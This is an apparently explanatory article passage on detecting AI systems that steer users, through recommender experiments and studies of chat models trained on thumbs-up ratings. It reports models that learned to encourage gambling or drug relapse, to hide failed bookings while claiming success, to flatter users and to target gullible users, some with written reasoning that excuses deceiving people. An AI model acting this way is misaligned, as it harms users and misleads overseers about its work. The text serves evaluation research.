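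Picking the item closest to her existing preferences doesn't prevent this. Unless the item matches them exactly, her preferences still move towards it, and people with slightly different tastes all end up liking the same thing. Dean and Morgenstern therefore study a different goal, keeping each person's preferences where they started. They show that a random mixture of items can do this if the range of items is wide enough and people become harder to influence over time. For example, two items might lie 30° to either side of her preferences. Showing her only one would eventually pull her preferences all the way to it, but if the system shows both equally often, the pulls cancel out on average.

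In this model, a blanket rule against preference shifts would forbid giving people whatever they like best. The platform would have to work continually to keep their preferences from shifting. Dean and Morgenstern suggest that this would be attractive where manipulation is unacceptable, but it would also prevent changes that Ashton and Franklin think some users welcome.

Random content isn't necessarily neutral either. Dean and Morgenstern cite an earlier proof that if people change in this way and all see the same randomly chosen items, they will almost certainly split into two opposed camps in the long run. The proof doesn't apply directly to the safe-shift experiments, because users there saw separate slates, but it suggests that a designer should check what random slates do to people before treating the result as natural.

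In the model, a narrow feed can also hide a person's original preferences. If the system has shown her only one item, her ratings reveal the angle between her preferences and that item, but not the direction in which they differ. If the items vary along every dimension of taste, an evaluator who knows how people's preferences change can work backwards from accurate ratings to narrow down her original preferences.

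### Experiments on real people

In the talk *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) asked whether recommendations are enough to manipulate people and whether real systems act on the incentive to do so. Field experiments have mainly addressed the first question.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some people got a balanced set of four recommendations, two from each side, while others got a slanted set, three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't. The average session lasted 23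 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos, and liberals chose 6 points more. But people's opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The only significant effects were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

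In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Increasing the extremity had no detectable effect. But moderates' opinions did depend on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, which makes it less likely that the experiments were unable to detect changes.

These results are good evidence against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise most people on these two issues. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, they provide little evidence about the effects of years of use or the effects on a small number of vulnerable people. The recommendations also didn't adapt to each person's viewing history, so the experiments didn't test a system that learns which videos will influence whom.

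Other researchers have compared people's viewing on YouTube with that of automated accounts. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes a co-author of one such paper, who concluded that somebody who followed the recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do. This suggests that people's own choices strongly affect what they watch. But those choices may reflect earlier recommendations, and automated accounts have no opinions that recommendations could change.

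Piccardi and colleagues experimented on people's own feeds on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange the feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension made no changes for three days. For the next week, it moved such posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

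The day after the experiment, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the recent trend in American polarisation. People also felt angrier and sadder while reading feeds with more hostile posts, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

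Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautions that the election had heightened people's emotions and that the effects were short-term. The expert also thinks the results help explain why earlier experiments had conflicting results, since those that only changed the balance of political views often had little effect.

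The most direct evidence about a platform's own algorithm comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. They paid the 4,965 participants to keep to their assigned feed (PsyPost, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on several issues. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour (Particle.news, *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*), but they didn't become more likely to call themselves Republicans or more hostile to Democrats (Bocconi University).

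Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views, according to Nature Asia. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Turning off a system that has already changed its users won't necessarily change them back, so an evaluator who tried only that might conclude that the system had never affected them. Earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects, but for this reason they are weaker evidence of harmlessness than they seemed.

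### Whether the change pays

An effect on people's attitudes doesn't show that the recommender gained anything by producing it. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues, the researchers chose how to alter the recommendations, and no system learned from the results. X's own algorithm did change opinions, but this could have been a side effect of selecting posts that got reactions. The increase in engagement doesn't show that changing opinions helped the algorithm, because more appealing posts would increase engagement even if nobody's opinion changed.

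The browser experiment found no clear evidence that hostile posts increase engagement. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the comparison group, and liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even a significant difference could have come from people reacting to the posts themselves rather than from a change in their attitudes.

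To test whether a change in users' attitudes leads them to click more, a platform could give two random groups different feeds for several weeks and then give both the same feed. If the group whose attitudes had shifted then clicked more, that would be some evidence that the shift increased clicks, although the first feed might also have changed their habits in other ways. The platform would then have to check whether its training credits earlier recommendations for later clicks. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) shows outside researchers how to rearrange feeds without a platform's help, but they usually can't find out exactly what the platform's system learns from.

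A small short-term effect does not rule out an incentive to change users. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a user who starts at an angle of 80° from an item rates it 0.17 before she sees it and 0.19 after one showing. An experiment that stopped there would probably miss the change, but a system that planned 30 showings ahead could raise her rating to 0.95.

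## Testing a language model for steering of its feedback

A chat model is easier to test for steering than a recommender system. A tester can send it the same message from two invented users, restart a conversation as often as she likes, and ask an earlier version the same questions. If she works for the developer, she also knows which ratings went into its training.

Many chat services let users mark a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training on those ratings can reward a model for steering people. If the developer trains the next version to earn more thumbs up, it can do so by being more useful, but also by flattering users or hiding its mistakes from them.

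### What a model can learn from thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, use the term *feedback gaming* for getting good ratings from people by harmful means such as manipulation and deception. They prefer it to Everitt and Hutter's "feedback tampering" because the model exploits the way people already rate replies without lastingly changing it. The model steers what people report but mostly doesn't change their preferences.

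The researchers tested whether ordinary training would produce feedback gaming in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, let the new version hold fresh conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They never reused any of their roughly 128,000 opening situations, so the model couldn't simply memorise what worked.

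| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling, and likes replies that support it | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, and gives better ratings afterwards if they do it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
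| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model mostly behaved well, although it already tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The researchers found the same pattern in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They were surprised by how fast the harmful behaviour appeared, because the method explores only through random variation in the model's replies, and the model's safety training favoured harmless replies.

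The advice setting comes closest to a case where the model changes the person and not just the rating, because the model's reply affected what the user did, which then affected the later ratings.

The researchers built these settings to reward bad behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices always turned out pleasantly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a common kind of training will produce such strategies if users reward them, but they can't show how often real users reward them. They also provide little evidence about slow influence. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became too unstable to produce more harm than it did with one or two turns.

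### When only a few users reward it

Realistically, not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement of a bad habit. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" simulated users, who rated harmful support highly, with others who rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while advising the rest appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

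The model could tell the users apart because each conversation came with notes about the person, like the memory feature of a commercial chatbot. The notes described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Because these notes might have made the task too easy, the researchers also tried other clues in a population that was half gameable. In one version, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

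Another version had no notes, and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

Paid raters are harder to single out in this way, because a model normally has no information about the person who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

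Standard tests largely failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The second checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and models trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

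Mixing safety data into training and filtering out harmful conversations both helped in some settings, but in others the harmful behaviour persisted or became subtler. Adding safety data could also improve a model's test scores without removing the behaviour, so a developer can't take better scores as proof that a repair worked.

### Pairs of users who differ in one trait

A more direct test is to write two versions of the same user that differ in one trait and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues did this with an invented man who was tempted to relapse into drug use. The trained model urged him to relapse when the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, and helped him resist when they described him as open to alternatives. Everything else about him was the same, so the trait must have caused the difference in replies.

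Suppose a tester submits the same weak short story to a writing assistant from two users. According to the notes, one has complained about harsh reviews and the other has thanked people for them. She collects several replies for each user, since a model's replies vary anyway. She also tries a pair of users who differ only in something irrelevant, such as their home town, to see how much variation to expect.

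A difference between the replies isn't necessarily wrong, since a good teacher words criticism more gently for a pupil who is easily discouraged. The tester needs one of the earlier criteria for manipulation to decide which differences count, and she should choose it before she reads the replies. For instance, she could require the assistant to point out the story's main flaw to both users but allow any tone.

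Matched pairs are very efficient if the tester has guessed the right trait. If a model mistreats 60% of the users who have that trait, four pairs give the tester a 97% chance of seeing at least one case. But the result with favourite colours shows that the trait may be something nobody would think to test. A developer can narrow the search by finding users who gave a thumbs up to replies that an outside judge considers bad, then checking what those users have in common. In the colour experiment, this would have pointed to red.

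### How many conversations to read

A random sample can turn up cases that the tester didn't think of, provided it is large enough. If a fraction $p$ of conversations are affected, the probability that $n$ random ones include none of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.02$, a tester who reads $n = 100$ conversations will miss the problem with probability $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, she needs to read 149 conversations, the smallest $n$ for which $0.98^n \le 0.05$.

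This assumes a judge who recognises every case. If the judge notices only 60% of them, the rate of detectable cases falls to 1.2%, and she needs 249 conversations. If 2% of *users* are affected but the subject comes up in only one in twenty of their conversations, 0.1% of all conversations are affected, and she needs 2,995.

False alarms add to the reviewing work. Suppose a language model judges 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are harmful. It catches 120 of those, but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is another 98. Somebody has to reread 218 conversations to find the 120. Once the tester has found a few real cases, she can turn them into matched pairs and find out what triggers the behaviour.

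The judge is often the weakest part of such a test. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, language models acting as judges were good at recognising open encouragement of harm in the therapy and politics settings. They often missed subtler nudges in the booking and advice settings, even though the booking judge had access to the failed tool calls and instructions to count hiding an error as deception. Where a log exists, the tester can get better results by comparing it with what the model told the user. If the log shows an error that the model didn't mention, the tester can identify the omission without relying on a judgement of tone.

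The sample also has to resemble the conversations used in training. A general benchmark is unlikely to include the mixture of trait and situation that triggers the behaviour. Outside testers usually cannot see the training conversations, and Williams and colleagues point out that only the people who trained the model can run this check. Outsiders may still find some of the learned behaviour, because it carried over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings.

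### Comparing the model with its earlier self

A harmful reply doesn't show that training on ratings caused it, since the model may have behaved that way all along. The tester should therefore give the same pairs to the version from before the training. Here is a made-up result, in which 2% of users have the trait:

| Share of harmful replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the trait | 3% | 63% |
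| The same users without it | 2% | 2% |
| All users | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Harm to users with the trait rises by 60 percentage points, which a tester could see from twenty conversations with each version. The average over all users rises by only 1.2 points, and she would need about 2,800 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Training can also change a model in ways that the ratings didn't reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so that emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied and amplified the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

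To tell these causes apart, a developer can train another copy the same way, but with ratings from simulated users who don't reward the suspected behaviour. If only the copy with gameable ratings starts to flatter people, the ratings are probably responsible. As with the unit test for hidden incentives, the developer decides beforehand which behaviour would count as a failure and doesn't have to look inside the model.

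### Why good ratings can't settle it

A developer who checks a model with the same ratings used to train it will tend to approve of whatever behaviour earned high ratings. Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

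The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release check specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

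That trial measured thumbs up and thumbs down, among other things, so it partly tested the model on the same kind of feedback it had been trained to earn. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better both in training and in the trial. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier post about the withdrawal, and 2% of them would be ten million people.

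The episode is good evidence that the usual release checks can miss a change that users notice within days. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the change. OpenAI altered several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

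Meta's researchers examined the ratings themselves. They trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, for example whether they would give it a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues concluded that these *user-signal models* were unsuitable for direct optimisation, for four reasons:

- Users often give no thumbs up to a clarifying question and wait for the final answer, so the predictions favour long answers over questions.
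- Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and goodbyes are common, so the predictions favour flattery.
- The balance of good and bad ratings differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a prediction can reflect the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.
- The predictions depend too much on how happy the user already was earlier in the conversation.

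All of these can happen even when the user isn't gullible. Someone who politely presses thumbs up when saying goodbye is sincere, but her rating still trains the model to give compliments. Meta continued to use two of the signals to help rank candidate replies for later training, which limits the pressure towards flattery but doesn't remove it.

One of Meta's failures suggests a useful check. Meta trained its main scoring models on annotators' comparisons of replies. For the twelfth version of the chat model, a scoring model trained on public conversations preferred the new replies 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. After release, active users used this version 2.9% less than the previous one. The researchers now treat a wide gap between the two preference rates, or a rate above 65%, as a sign that the chat model has learned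 to exploit a scoring model.

To detect steering, a tester needs to do more than Meta did. Meta judged success by how many people used the characters and how much they used them, in seven-day trials. A model that made its users dependent on it could do very well by that standard.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured honesty separately from approval. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer to a competing text. Another model then checked each text for problems such as false claims about a product. In nine of ten comparisons, some kinds of problem became more common after training, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

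The percentages in the paper's summary are relative changes, so they sound more dramatic than the underlying rates. The largest, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. A 14% increase in misleading sales pitches was a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. Disinformation in the other model's social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, the one exception among the ten results. Training for approval often made honesty somewhat worse in these simulations, but some of the changes were tiny.

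El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This shows that something the model learned from a simulated audience also worked on real people. The trained pitches may also have been better written, so the result doesn't show that people preferred them for their false claims.

### Whether people change

Counting a model's manipulative replies doesn't show whether they affect anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured separately how often a model gave such replies and whether they affected people. Its nine studies used Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

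Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In half of these chats, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other half, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

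In the chats about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. Yet people's opinions and actions on public policy didn't differ significantly between the two groups. In the other subjects, the instructions made people more likely to strengthen an opinion about an investment and to switch to the supplement that the model favoured.

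People changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged others. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

A tester therefore can't measure the effect of manipulative replies by counting them. She also can't treat every change of opinion as manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The comparison group read cards instead of chatting, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the conversation itself.

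Results from one place or subject may not apply elsewhere. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model's effect was strongest in finance and weakest in health. The model also used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, so the simulated participants were an imperfect substitute.

These studies gave the model its goal in the instructions, so they don't show what a model learns from ratings. To find out, a developer could randomly assign volunteers to chat with the model from either before or after it was trained on ratings, then survey both groups about a low-stakes subject outside the chat. If the later version got better ratings but left people with more false beliefs, that would be strong evidence of feedback gaming.

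Waiting for complaints is a poor alternative to testing. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily noticed breaches of strong norms, such as false claims of authority. They often missed flattery and excessive politeness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, and a few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or entertaining. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, but some participants would have given a manipulative reply a thumbs up.

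### Testing for intent

If a model flatters people, a developer may want to know whether it does so to get good ratings. Training may remove the flattery if it is just a fixed habit, but a model that plans for ratings may then look for another way to get them.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that a tester can apply to behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Suppose falsely claiming a successful booking earns a rating of 8 and admitting the error earns 3. If the model were sure of an 8 either way, admitting the error would be just as good. So the tester makes the rating independent of the reply, for example by telling the model that the user has already given the rating. If the model now admits the error,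 the rating was probably part of its reason for lying.

The earlier test blocks a system's method of influence and checks whether it finds a new one. This test instead removes the need for influence, so it can reveal what a method is for even when the model knows no other.

The result is harder to interpret if the model keeps lying. Training may have strengthened the lie because it earned good ratings, without teaching the model anything about ratings, though the user is misled either way. If the model stops lying, it may have done so because the message about ratings sounded like a test. The tester can partly check this by adding an equally odd but irrelevant message to a second set of conversations, such as a note that the user has just changed their password.

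Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but reading it may not reliably show whether a model is steering its feedback. Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained therapy models a private space for such reasoning. With gameable users, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to their well-being, even when that meant misreading the notes about them. Sometimes it also wrote that it should manipulate or deceive them for their own good. It had never used such a space during the training on ratings, so its justifications had changed along with its behaviour. When the researchers asked it in general terms whether recommending drug use could ever be excusable, it said no.

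The researchers hesitate to treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. Their very insistent prompt also repeatedly asked the model to explain its motives, and some of what it wrote may be a response to that. In the booking setting, the private space also changed the model's behaviour. The model usually invented details of a successful booking when it had no private space, but when it had one, it invented nothing and still didn't mention the error.

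If a model writes that it plans to mislead someone, the tester has a good reason to investigate, but harmless-looking reasoning is little reassurance.
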